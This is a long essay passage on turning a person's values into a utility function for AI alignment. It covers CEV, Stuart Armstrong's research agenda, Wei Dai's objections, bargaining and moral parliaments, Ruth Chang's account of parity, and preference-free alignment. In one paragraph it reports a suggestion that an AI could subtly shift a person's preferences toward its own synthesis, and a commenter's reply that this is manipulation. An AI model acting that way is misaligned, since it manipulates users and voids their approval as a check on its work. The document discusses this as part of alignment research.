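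In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Armstrong makes a similar complaint about reflective equilibrium. Very simple preferences reach it very easily, as do completely flat ones, which rank everything equally. If we require only that a morality be consistent by its own standards, we could move arbitrarily far from a person's values before finding one that qualifies.

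### Where to stop checking

Having someone check each step of the idealisation might not prevent this, because a series of approved steps can still end badly. Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to become more compassionate and to keep wanting this. He changes in steps, and each self approves of the next. After some steps he values insects as much as humans. Later he values rocks as much as humans, and he gets rid of humanity because of the damage people do to mountains.

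Carlsmith asks how thorough the checking would have to be. Suppose we define Ruth's values as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, provided that another ten copies would endorse each step after thinking about it for a thousand years. We could just as well choose a hundred copies or a billion years, or add a third group to check the second. Carlsmith says it feels like a game of naming the largest number. If we start with one Ruth and give every copy ten checkers, the sixth level of checkers has a million copies, and nobody has checked their work.

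This differs from checking a sum, where we can stop once the remaining risk of error is too small to matter. If each independent check misses an error one time in ten, three checks will all miss it one time in a thousand. But if there is no independent truth about value, the final procedure defines the right answer for Ruth, so stopping one level earlier may give her different values, not just a slightly higher chance of error.

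Frankfurt used the same comparison in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), partly to answer the charge that his stopping point was arbitrary. Someone checking a sum can reasonably stop when she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Likewise, he thought, a person can commit herself to a desire when she expects that more reflection wouldn't change her mind. This works well for Ruth's envy, which she would probably disown however long she thought about it. It works less well for her two worlds, because her conclusion may depend on the order in which she reads. A brainwashed person can also be just as confident that she would never change her mind.

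Armstrong suggests consulting the earlier selves along with the later ones. He would aim for what he thinks is good now, what his idealised self would think is good, and what that self's idealised self would think is good. The first of these selves would object to removing humanity. But we would still have to decide how much each self counts. If the first has a veto, Ruth can never outgrow a prejudice, and if it has only a small vote, the later selves could outvote it and choose the mountains.

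### The wished-for self in CEV

CEV combines a person's actual wishes with idealised ones. One of its conditions is that people be "more the people we wished we were". That wish comes from people as they are now, but the AI also works out how the wish would develop.

Yudkowsky explains this with Fred, who has decided to murder Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he invented the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in celestial beings. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include the murder.

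That seems the right conclusion, but the last part of the argument works equally well in reverse. Suppose another Fred belongs to a gang. He pities Steve but wants to be harder. If his pity faded, he would be horrified that he had nearly let Steve live. In both cases we weaken the attitude that Fred disowns and then judge by the attitudes that remain, so it isn't surprising that the result agrees with them. Yudkowsky could reply that the gangster's wish to be hard would not survive more knowledge and a better upbringing. That may well be true, but then his wish about himself does not settle the matter, and we have to rely on the rest of the idealisation.

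The wish to be a better person can settle a choice, but it can also make the result less certain. Yudkowsky says that someone who can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. But if she is unsure what kind of person to become, her uncertainty could affect millions of later decisions.

Under CEV, the AI should also extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. Before working out what Fred's extrapolated self would recommend, it should determine whether Fred wants a given desire to count at all. The AI needs some method to answer that question, and Yudkowsky accepts that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers must supply the first method.

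In one version of the proposal, very distant selves can forbid things more easily than they can demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably advanced selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake we have, but probably not filling our lives with it. Making it easier to forbid than to demand is a sensible precaution if later selves are more likely to be right about dangers than about ideals, though it gives a lot of weight to keeping things as they are.

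Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and either approve or reject it. This would bring present attitudes back in at the end. But he points out that the interracial marriages of 2000 would have disgusted many people in 1800, including most abolitionists. He leaves open whether a judge is needed. If the judge can reject only an obvious catastrophe, someone has to decide what counts as one, and if she can reject whatever disgusts her, her present attitudes decide the outcome.

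### Armstrong's search for an adequate result

Armstrong's June 2019 research agenda contains the most detailed attempt to build a utility function from a person's own attitudes. He aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one, because he doesn't think there is a true function to discover and because people have conflicting views even about how to construct one.

An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, defines an "adequate" result as one that does not lead to disaster according to the person's current values. Any strong value or meta-value she holds must also strongly influence the result, unless her other values point strongly the other way. According to the post, people who aim for elegance tend to fail either by producing a complete theory that ignores most of what people care about, such as the theory that only pleasure matters, or by studying a tiny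 part of the problem in great detail, as in the many papers on trolley cases.

Armstrong treats what he calls partial preferences as the basic pieces of a person's values. Ruth has one if she imagines going to the cinema with a friend, then alone, and judges that the first would be better. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out almost everything else. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong explains that people's words and actions can both misrepresent what they want, but that when people knowingly lie, what they say differs from what they judge in their own minds.

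This is a normative assumption, as Armstrong accepts, but it isn't an arbitrary one. It also gives us more evidence than behaviour alone. To use it, we would have to find out what the parts of a mental model stand for, and Armstrong proposes to test our interpretations by checking what they predict. If we think a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, but it occurs only when people are having sex, we have misread it.

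At any moment, Ruth has only a few such judgements in mind. To find the rest, we would ask her short, neutral questions about imaginary situations. Armstrong excludes long chains of persuasion because they could get people to endorse almost anything. He also gives less weight to judgements about very strange situations, where things that usually go together no longer do. For example, he imagines people bred to be slaves, who strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. We are used to slavery being forced on people, and to people mostly enjoying what they want, so our usual reactions conflict.

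The construction then has five steps:

1. Group similar partial preferences, and extend each group so that it ranks every possible world on that one subject. Ruth's wish to see this film with this friend would join her other preferences about films and company.
2. Put the groups on a common scale. Armstrong gives the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0.
3. Give each group a weight according to how strongly Ruth holds the preferences in it.
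4. Raise or lower these weights according to her meta-preferences.
5. Combine the results into one utility function.

Armstrong normally adds preferences about the world together. For preferences about what kind of person to be, which he thinks are more fragile, he instead uses a smooth version of the minimum, which depends mainly on the lowest score. Suppose Ruth wants to be honest and kind. A life that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for kindness has a higher total than one that scores 0.45 for each, but Armstrong's method would favour the second because its lowest score is higher.

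Each meta-preference can change only the weights of preferences below it, which avoids circles. A weak one need not outweigh strong love or sympathy. This partly answers Watson, since a meta-preference's influence depends on its strength. But it can still change the weights of other preferences, which ordinary desires can't do. Ruth's wish to be free of envy can reduce the weight of her envy, but not the other way round.

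Ruth may also have views about the method itself, for instance that simple preferences should count for more. Armstrong lets strong views of this kind change the method, but he combines them using his own default rules so that the process always reaches an answer. This ends the regress only because he chose a stopping point.

### Bacon, slimness and liposuction

A case from *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* shows how this works, here with invented numbers and the scale from the later agenda. Ruth likes bacon and wants to stay slim. If she eats bacon only on Sundays, she gets 80 per cent of the enjoyment of eating it daily and keeps 80 per cent of the slimness of never eating it. Her preference for bacon has a strength of 0.8, and her preference for slimness has a strength of 0.5. She also has a meta-preference, of strength 0.7, that short-term pleasures should count for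 less, which lowers the weight of bacon to 0.1.

| Choice | Bacon score | Slimness score | Total before the meta-preference | Total after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never eat bacon | −1.5 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.35 |
| Eat it on Sundays | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Eat it every day | 1 | −1.5 | 0.05 | −0.65 |

The compromise wins easily before we apply the meta-preference, but giving up bacon wins narrowly afterwards. If the meta-preference had a strength below 0.675, Ruth would still eat bacon on Sundays. However strong it was, it could reduce the weight given to her desire for bacon no further than zero, because disowning a desire isn't the same as wanting the opposite. For example, someone who thinks she shouldn't worry about her weight doesn't necessarily want to be fat.

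Now suppose Ruth could have liposuction at no cost or risk, so that she could eat bacon every day and stay slim. This would score 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, ignoring the meta-preference and the change in the averages. She has never thought about liposuction. She would be against it if she first heard about it in a sentence beginning "lazy people can cheat by", but wouldn't mind it if the sentence began "efficient people can optimise by".

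The post proposes that an AI predict how strongly Ruth would object in each of many possible futures, then average over the futures in which she formed her view without undue influence. Suppose her objection has strength 1 in some of these futures and 0 in the rest, and avoiding liposuction is worth as many points as the average. If she objects in half of them, Sunday bacon scores 0.65 + 0.5 = 1.15, and liposuction wins with 1.3. If she objects in two thirds, Sunday bacon wins by about 1.32 to 1.3. So the result depends on which futures count as free from undue influence, and the post acknowledges that it doesn't fully define this. Averaging is also odd because the real Ruth will end up either objecting or not minding, so the AI would act on a half-hearted objection that she never has.

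By 2019, Armstrong had changed this part of the method to start from Ruth's answers to short questions at about the present time, with her future views as an optional addition. He made the change because a person's future preferences could be almost anything. He said that, with enough pressure, one future version of him is a Nazi and others are saints, so he needs present criteria to decide which of them to consult. The change makes manipulation harder, but the problem with liposuction remains, because even a short question about liposuction has to describe it somehow.

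### Is "adequate" good enough?

Wei Dai doubted that the first step of the construction was possible. He values positive conscious experiences, but he has no idea how to extend this preference to every possible world, because he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He thought we might first have to understand what people do when they do philosophy, and then teach that to an AI. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to an earlier stage, where we work out what people's concepts refer to, and agreed that existing machine learning could not solve it.

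Dai also objected that the approach assumes there are no independent moral truths. If the right moral theory is that we should create as much pleasure as possible, and Armstrong's method gave that theory only a small share of the universe's resources, Dai would consider the result terrible. Armstrong said he would defer to a moral theory if somebody gave compelling reasons for it, but he thought it very unlikely that anyone would. He was willing to add some moral realist assumptions, because he expected them to move the result only from one adequate outcome to another.

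Armstrong and Dai seem to disagree partly about what counts as a terrible outcome. Armstrong thinks most people would mind a large loss in something they care about, such as freedom or length of life, even if they gained a lot of something else. He thinks they are much less troubled by falling far short of the best possible future. Dai said he didn't think this was true of him, and Armstrong answered that Dai might not be the most typical of people. Armstrong is probably right about that, but then the same result can be adequate for most people and a disaster for Dai.

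Many people's meta-preferences also seemed terrible to Dai. Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That would help Huckleberry Finn, but we would need to know which meta-preferences are terrible, and Huck himself would judge this wrongly. The agenda removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but Armstrong accepts that someone who is selfish or bigoted for other reasons will have a selfish or bigoted utility function.

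Dai was less worried about someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. But he thought an AI would have to learn to do philosophy itself to respect this wish. Armstrong expected his method to produce something that MacAskill would find understandable but rather ad hoc. This meets the standard of adequacy, though it may not satisfy MacAskill's wish to follow the arguments wherever they led.

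Armstrong hopes that small changes to the method won't affect how good the result is, even if they make the result very different. Suppose one version of a person's values weights total and average happiness equally, and another weights them 45 to 55. A powerful AI might create very different worlds for the two versions, and each world might look very bad by the other's standard. But hardly anyone is committed to exactly equal weights, so if the first world is acceptable to the person, the second should be too. This is a good argument about small changes in weight if both versions include everything else she cares about, but it doesn't cover larger choices, such as whether to consult her future selves.

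Another commenter asked how we could be confident that the ideal version of the method captures what people care about. Armstrong had argued that even a rough approximation would avoid obvious disasters. For example, an AI that considered ending all human contact because it is sometimes painful would know as well as we do that most people don't want total loneliness. The commenter accepted this only if the method being approximated is a good definition of human preferences. Armstrong said that much of the agenda is an argument that it is, and that this needs more research.

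*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic response, likens its objection to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton observed that general methods with a lot of computing power have tended to beat systems that researchers built their own knowledge into. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer raised this point, Armstrong answered that in Sutton's examples we know what success looks like, such as winning a game or classifying a picture correctly. We can't test a person's utility function this way, since we have no correct one to compare it with. We couldn't learn from more data how far to simplify the person's values, so somebody has to decide.

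Another doubt is whether to aim for a utility function at all. Armstrong wants one because inconsistent preferences tend to drift, so that where a person ends up depends on the order in which things happen to her. But in 2018 Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. For example, one reward function made it perfectly rational for Ruth to eat the cake and regret it. Having a utility function therefore doesn't by itself make someone's behaviour sensible or stable. Armstrong agrees that utility functions can represent almost any preferences, including ones that look absurdly inconsistent. He says that if Ruth really wants her choices to depend on the order of events, we should write this into the function deliberately rather than leave it to chance.

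Armstrong thought his approach had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. He thought contradictions in people's values were relatively easy to deal with, and that gaps were the hard part. His later work on extending concepts to unfamiliar situations is mainly about those gaps.

Armstrong was especially worried that people might reject any utility function an AI gave them, simply because it came from an AI. Ruth might look at a careful synthesis of her values and say that no machine will tell her what she wants. Armstrong thinks we may be able to ignore her objection if it applies equally to every result, and that we can take it into account if she objects to some results less than others. He also suggested involving her in the construction, or even having the AI subtly shift her preferences towards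 the result if it seemed safe enough. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Shifting her preferences would also make her approval worthless as a test, because an honest synthesis that she had rejected would pass once the AI had manipulated her into accepting it.

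## What can be done if no renormalisation is uniquely right?

If several renormalisations of Ruth's values are defensible, she may be able to act sensibly without choosing among them, for instance by doing only what they all recommend. We need to check whether each such response avoids the choice or still requires it at another step.

### Acting on what they all agree about

Call a renormalisation admissible if it comes from a procedure that a thoughtful person could defend. The most cautious response is to prefer one option to another only when every admissible renormalisation does. For the traveller with circular preferences, the admissible orders might be the three equally small repairs:

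| Order | New York or San Francisco? | San Francisco or Los Angeles? | Los Angeles or New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | New York | San Francisco | New York |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | San Francisco | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | New York | Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| Majority of the three | New York | San Francisco | Los Angeles |

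The three orders disagree about every pair of cities, so she can't use the rule to choose where to go. But all three can rank every city above a week in hospital, so she can at least use the rule to decide against the hospital.

She can also use the rule to judge risks. Suppose each order scores its top city 1, its middle city 0.5 and its bottom city 0, and all three score the hospital −10. The most attractive swap is from a bottom city to a top one. If that swap has a probability *p* of putting her in hospital, its expected score is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is above the 0 she would get by staying only if *p* is below 1 in 11. Any swap with a higher risk than that is therefore worse than staying on all three orders.

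By the same reasoning, Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for him to torture cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to. This seems right, but someone has to decide which selves are remotely plausible. Admitting another self can reduce the agreement but never increase it, and two selves with exactly opposite utility functions would share no preferences. Deciding whom to admit is easier than choosing a winner, because we can exclude the cat torturer without ranking everyone else, but it is still hard in disputed cases. If we admit the procedure that led to the happiness machines, the rule doesn't imply that Ruth should prefer the common-sense utopia.

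The traveller also has to do something when the orders disagree. If she stays at home until they agree, she may end up with an option that ranks below every city in all three orders.

Voting doesn't break the deadlock if the three orders count equally. As the bottom row of the table shows, a majority prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, which is the circle we were trying to repair. If each order gives 2 points to its top city and 1 to its middle city, the cities tie at 3 points each. Unequal weights can still fail. Weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent produce the same circle, with majorities of 70, 70 and 60 per cent. If one order has more than half the weight, it wins every vote, so whoever set the weights has chosen the result.

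### Sharing influence

We could instead give each renormalisation a share of the outcome. Philosophers sometimes imagine a moral parliament, whose members each represent one moral view and debate, vote and make deals. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Eckersley objects that a parliament still has to find an exchange rate between the views.

A bargaining method proposed by the mathematician John Nash partly answers this objection. It chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the members' gains, each measured from a fallback, which is what happens if they reach no agreement. If we double every number in one member's utility function, all the products double too, so the same outcome wins. We therefore don't need to put the members' utilities on a common scale, but we still have to choose the fallback, the members and their weights.

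Suppose two renormalisations of Ruth have 100 units of resources to share. One values only pleasure and the other only achievement, and each gets one unit of value from each unit of resources. The table shows how much pleasure and achievement Nash's method produces:

| What we settle in advance | Pleasure / achievement if they must divide the resources | Pleasure / achievement if one use serves both |
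|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, and a fallback worth nothing to either | 50 / 50 | 90 / 90 |
| A fallback with 40 units of pleasure and no achievement | 70 / 30 | 90 / 90 |
| Double weight for pleasure | 67 / 33 | 90 / 90 |
| A second member who values only achievement | 33 / 67 | 90 / 90 |

In the middle column, the result depends entirely on what we settled before the bargaining. The last column adds what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which serves two views at once. The hybrid good here is a kind of life both blissful and full of achievement, and each unit of resources spent on it produces 0.9 units of each value. The members then choose it in every row, so we no longer have to agree on the fallback, the membership or the weights.

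Forethought thinks people with different views can also gain a great deal by trading. Suppose most people want the common-sense utopia, and a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group could have all the other galaxies, which would give each nearly everything it wanted.

But Forethought thinks two views are unlikely to gain much from a deal if each values resources without limit and has one particular best use for them. Similar views can also have less to offer each other than very different ones. In Forethought's example, two people both care about worship but have different gods, so either could probably make a better deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment. This is a worry for renormalisations of the same person, because they often care about the same things. If two versions of Ruth agree that only happiness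 matters but disagree about which experiences are the happiest, there may be no experience that satisfies both.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover gives up some resources. In an imaginary parliament, we can prevent this by stipulating that if members fail to agree, none of them harms what another values. Real people would need a legal system to enforce such a rule, and Forethought isn't sure that they would all accept one or that it would last.

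The timing of the bargain matters too. People who want a comfortable life need few resources to be satisfied now, but once they are very rich, they may want more without limit, which would make a deal much harder to reach. Bargaining works well if a good compromise exists. Otherwise, choosing the rules and timing largely decides the outcome.

### Settling for good enough

If maximising the wrong function is dangerous, perhaps we should satisfice instead, which means accepting any option that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. Suppose the traveller can't decide whether range or variance normalisation is right for her four holidays. We can score each holiday under each method as a percentage of the best one, counting the coach tour as 0. The hut then scores 95 per cent under range and 100 under variance, the farm 100 and 90, and her sister's flat 95 and 85.

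If 85 per cent under both methods is good enough, she can go to any of the three. At 90 per cent only the hut and the farm pass, at 95 per cent only the hut does, and at 96 per cent none does. A low standard lets her choose without settling which method is right, but a high one can determine her choice by itself. People disagree about the right standard, as Armstrong and Dai did when they discussed whether an adequate future would be good enough. Satisficing also doesn't protect against omitted values, because an option can pass every test we thought of and still be terrible in a way we didn't test for.

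Eckersley proposes that systems making important decisions about human lives should be openly uncertain about their goals. His main reason is a set of results in population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist. One result, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a large, equal population of very happy people and uses four plausible principles:

1. If we make everyone slightly happier and add people whose lives are barely worth living, the result is no worse.
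2. If we add enough of these people, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good as this unequal one, even if everyone in it is only slightly better off than the people we added.
3. If we then make everyone in the equal population slightly happier, the result is better, though their lives are still barely worth living.
4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

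If we start with the population in the fourth principle, the first three principles imply that the final population is better than the original, but the fourth implies that it isn't, so no ranking of populations can satisfy all four. Ruth's trouble with her two worlds may therefore come from a conflict between principles she finds plausible, not from a failure to think hard enough.

Eckersley describes two ways to represent such a conflict. One is a partial order, which leaves some comparisons open. He proves that leaving only one comparison in a circle open is never enough. If the traveller keeps New York over San Francisco and San Francisco over Los Angeles, she must also rank New York above Los Angeles, by transitivity, so she can't leave that comparison open. She has to leave at least two open. But she can keep any one of her three preferences, so unless she leaves all three comparisons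 open, she still has to choose which preference to keep.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Every ranking breaks at least one preference in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each preference must add up to at least 1. In a circle of three preferences, at least one must therefore have at least a one-third chance of being broken. The traveller can reach this minimum by giving each repaired order a probability of one third. In Arrhenius's circle of four principles, the minimum is one quarter.

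These probabilities make sense if there is a correct ranking that nobody knows. Eckersley says they are also compatible with the view that nobody could ever know it. But if there is no correct ranking, it isn't clear what a one-third chance that New York is better could mean. The numbers then seem to be weights again, and someone has to choose them.

An uncertain system also needs a rule for acting when it can't tell which option is better. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie, though he accepts that none of these is ideal. If the system asks the traveller about the cities, for example, she will give the same circular answers. Choosing at random among well-supported options at least doesn't favour the same values every time, but it works better for repeated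 small decisions than for a single choice between Ruth's worlds, where one random pick would decide the whole outcome.

He also suggests that uncertainty could make powerful AI systems safer, because a system that isn't sure of its goal may have less reason to take power away from people who would oppose it. If this conjecture is true, we have a reason to keep a system's goals uncertain even if doing so doesn't solve the problem of choosing a renormalisation.

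### Postponing the choice

Ruth could put off choosing and try to keep her options open. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar for humanity, which they call a long reflection. People would first make the world reasonably safe, then spend a long time working out what they value before doing anything irreversible.

One of Carlsmith's readers described an argument for deferring to reflection. If different ways of reflecting would lead to the same values, someone who acts on her present convictions could miss the answer. If they would lead to different values, no result has a better claim than another, so she loses nothing by reflecting. The reader rejected the last step, because someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary. The argument is therefore much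 stronger for someone like Ruth, who has no settled view about her two worlds, than for someone who is already sure.

Even for her, waiting favours one option over another. If people go on having children and dying at about eighty while they reflect, the world in the meantime will be much more like her world of ten billion than her world of long lives. The delay settles the question for everyone who dies before a choice is made. If nobody may make a major change until everyone agrees, people who like the present arrangements get what they want for as long as the disagreement lasts.

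Waiting can also change who has influence when the reflection ends. Forethought points out that people who care about the distant future may save more and have more children. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth, and one's grows by 2 per cent a year while the other's grows by 1 per cent. After a century, the first group has about 73 per cent of the total, and after five centuries it has more than 99 per cent. If they then bargain according to their wealth, the patient group will get nearly everything, even if nobody has found a good argument for its values. We could fix each group's share of influence at the start, but then we would have to settle the weights before reflecting.

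The designers would also have to decide how people reflect. Someone could consult an AI adviser that questions everything, or one that assumes her religion is true and only works out what follows. If people may alter their own minds, those who began with similar values could become very different. Free public debate might encourage the competition for status that worries Dai, while strict limits on debate could keep out good arguments. Some ideas might also capture everyone who considers them, like the one Carlsmith imagined. A rule against such ideas would be useful, but its enforcers would have to distinguish them from truths that are just very convincing.

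Finally, people may not want to act on the results. Forethought compares explaining the conclusions of a million years of reflection to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The designers must decide whether people can reject conclusions they can't understand, and therefore whether present attitudes can overrule reflection.

It can still be sensible to wait. Nearly all defensible renormalisations would probably favour avoiding extinction and correcting factual mistakes before making permanent decisions. But some designs favour patience, some favour present arrangements and some favour whoever argues best, so we have to choose among these biases before we start.

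### Creating values by commitment

In Carlsmith's version of endless reflection, he imagines himself as a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He then lets it copy itself, experiment with its own mind and build a whole civilisation of ghosts, which reports back on what it values. He would readily defer to the ghosts at first, but he becomes less confident as they grow stranger. Eventually, asking whether they have gone wrong seems more like deciding whether to trust them than like discovering something.

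Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisers and that none of them has final authority. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, and they have to do so throughout their reflection, not only at the end.

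He supports this by showing what can happen to someone who only tries to match an ideal. Suppose Ruth should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, she asks what she should do, and the answer is whatever she would do in her current situation. But she would try to do what she should, so she is back where she started, and at some point she simply has to choose.

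Such a choice seems bound to be arbitrary. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer to this, but he thinks the choice differs from picking between two identical things because the chooser needn't be indifferent. One reader replied that some arbitrariness is unavoidable, since everyone has to start from desires and instincts they didn't choose.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more developed account of choices like this. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) illustrates it with someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely on taste. She has tried both, and neither tastes better to her. If they were equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it the better choice, because she likes pie more with cream. But she may still not prefer it to the sorbet. Chang says the two desserts are on a par, a fourth way for options to compare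 besides better, worse and equal. The extra happy day tested our Ruth's two worlds in the same way, so they seem to be on a par too.

Chang argues that ignorance can't explain every case like this, because the person choosing between two desserts already knows how each tastes to her. The lack of a common unit doesn't explain it either. We have no unit for the enjoyment of watching television or falling in love, yet most people could easily choose between them. Chang also thinks that if the options couldn't be compared at all, we couldn't explain how people choose rationally between them.

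When the reasons on each side run out, Chang thinks a person can create a new one by committing herself to an option. The draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025) distinguishes committing from drifting. Someone who could share her life with any of three men may commit herself to one, which gives her new reasons and changes what she has reason to do later. Or she may drift into life with him, choosing him for his good qualities without putting herself behind the choice. He is then still on a par with the other two, and an invitation from one of them would have a stronger claim on her than if she had committed herself.

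This explains how a commitment differs from a coin toss. If Ruth commits herself to long lives, she gains a reason to support research on ageing, whereas a coin toss that favoured the smaller world would give her no such reason. But Chang holds that reasons can't guide the commitment itself, so her account doesn't remove the arbitrariness that worried Carlsmith. It does explain why a choice can matter so much even when nothing required the person to choose that way.

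Chang also insists that the commitment must actually happen. In her example, a hiring program rates two candidates as on a par, one more productive and the other more creative. The committee commits to productivity, and the program then gives it slightly more weight in later cases. It would have been wrong to change the weights based only on a prediction of this commitment, even a correct one, because the committee's values would not yet have changed. Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't settle such choices, and Chang thinks we should design AI to recognise them and hand them back to people.

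If she is right, we can't calculate Ruth's complete utility function from the facts about her today, because some of her values don't exist until she commits herself to them. Ruth still has to make the choice herself, and neither option would be a mistake.

A critic could say that the options are only vaguely comparable, and that we could settle which is better by making "better" more precise. Chang replies that we may settle a vague case arbitrarily, as when we decide whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus, but that we may not toss a coin over whether a child should go into foster care. This is a fairly good reply, though we might reject the coin toss because we suspect there is a right answer we haven't found.

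Commitment also has a limited scope. The traveller definitely prefers New York to San Francisco, so by her own account the cities aren't on a par, and Chang's theory doesn't obviously allow her to break the circle by committing to one of them. If Ruth commits to a world of long lives and her brother commits to the larger one, each gains a reason for their choice, but they can't both have the world they chose.

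### Doing without a utility function

Perhaps we should stop trying to produce a utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences, partly because a utility function describes those preferences badly. They cite experiments in which people's preferences have gaps. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a rich country with no political freedom. She may find neither better, as Ruth does with her two worlds.

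They also argue that preferences aren't basic. People evaluate options using concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. A utility function records the final scores but not the reasons, which we need to work out how someone's preferences would extend to new cases.

The usual reply is that anyone with gaps in her preferences can lose out. Suppose the traveller leaves all comparisons between cities open and has a ticket to New York that includes a free dinner. Since she prefers neither city, she may swap it for a ticket to San Francisco, and then swap that for a ticket to New York without the dinner. She is now worse off than when she started, whichever of the three orders we use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under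 this rule, she would refuse the second swap and go to San Francisco.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with an argument of this kind. He assumes that a rational choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer available. The traveller's rule violates this assumption, since she refuses New York only because of a dinner she can't get back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we should doubt the assumption. Their view is plausible, since remembering what one has given up seems a sensible way to avoid losses. But under her rule, where she ends up depends on which swap came first. Armstrong wanted a utility function largely to prevent this kind of drift.

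Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role rather than preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A utility function may be fine for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against price. A general assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance. It shouldn't assume it knows what Ruth wants, or pretend to know which option is better when she faces a hard choice. It should help her make an informed decision, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people for her.

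This has a clear advantage over the earlier proposals. An assistant that helps Ruth compare flats doesn't need to know how she would rank every possible world, so we can leave most of her values unrepaired. It also fits Chang's view, because Ruth still makes the hard choices herself.

But what counts as "good assistance" is open to dispute. Suppose Ruth asks for another slice of cake after saying that she shouldn't eat any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, so the assistant has to decide whether Ruth's request or her earlier statement expresses her values. They suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. This may well be a good way to interpret people, but it is another normative assumption. It would favour a prejudice Ruth had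 thought about for years over a sudden feeling of sympathy.

The negotiation raises similar problems. Suppose most users would enjoy a program that reproduces copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we might let the copyright holders veto it, and that when we judge which outputs are harmful, we might give most weight to the people those outputs would harm. Both suggestions seem fair, but adopting them means deciding who takes part and how much each of them counts, as we would have to do for a moral parliament. Somebody also has to decide what happens if the negotiators don't agree.

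Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their arguments brief and not decisive. They don't claim that a system with a utility function could never be safe, and they say it is still unclear how to build gaps into a system's preferences on a large scale. Their proposal is most convincing for assistants that leave the large decisions to people, but it gives much less help to the people making them. If Ruth sat on a committee that had to choose between her two worlds, a good assistant would explain the options and decline to say which was better, and the committee would still have to vote.
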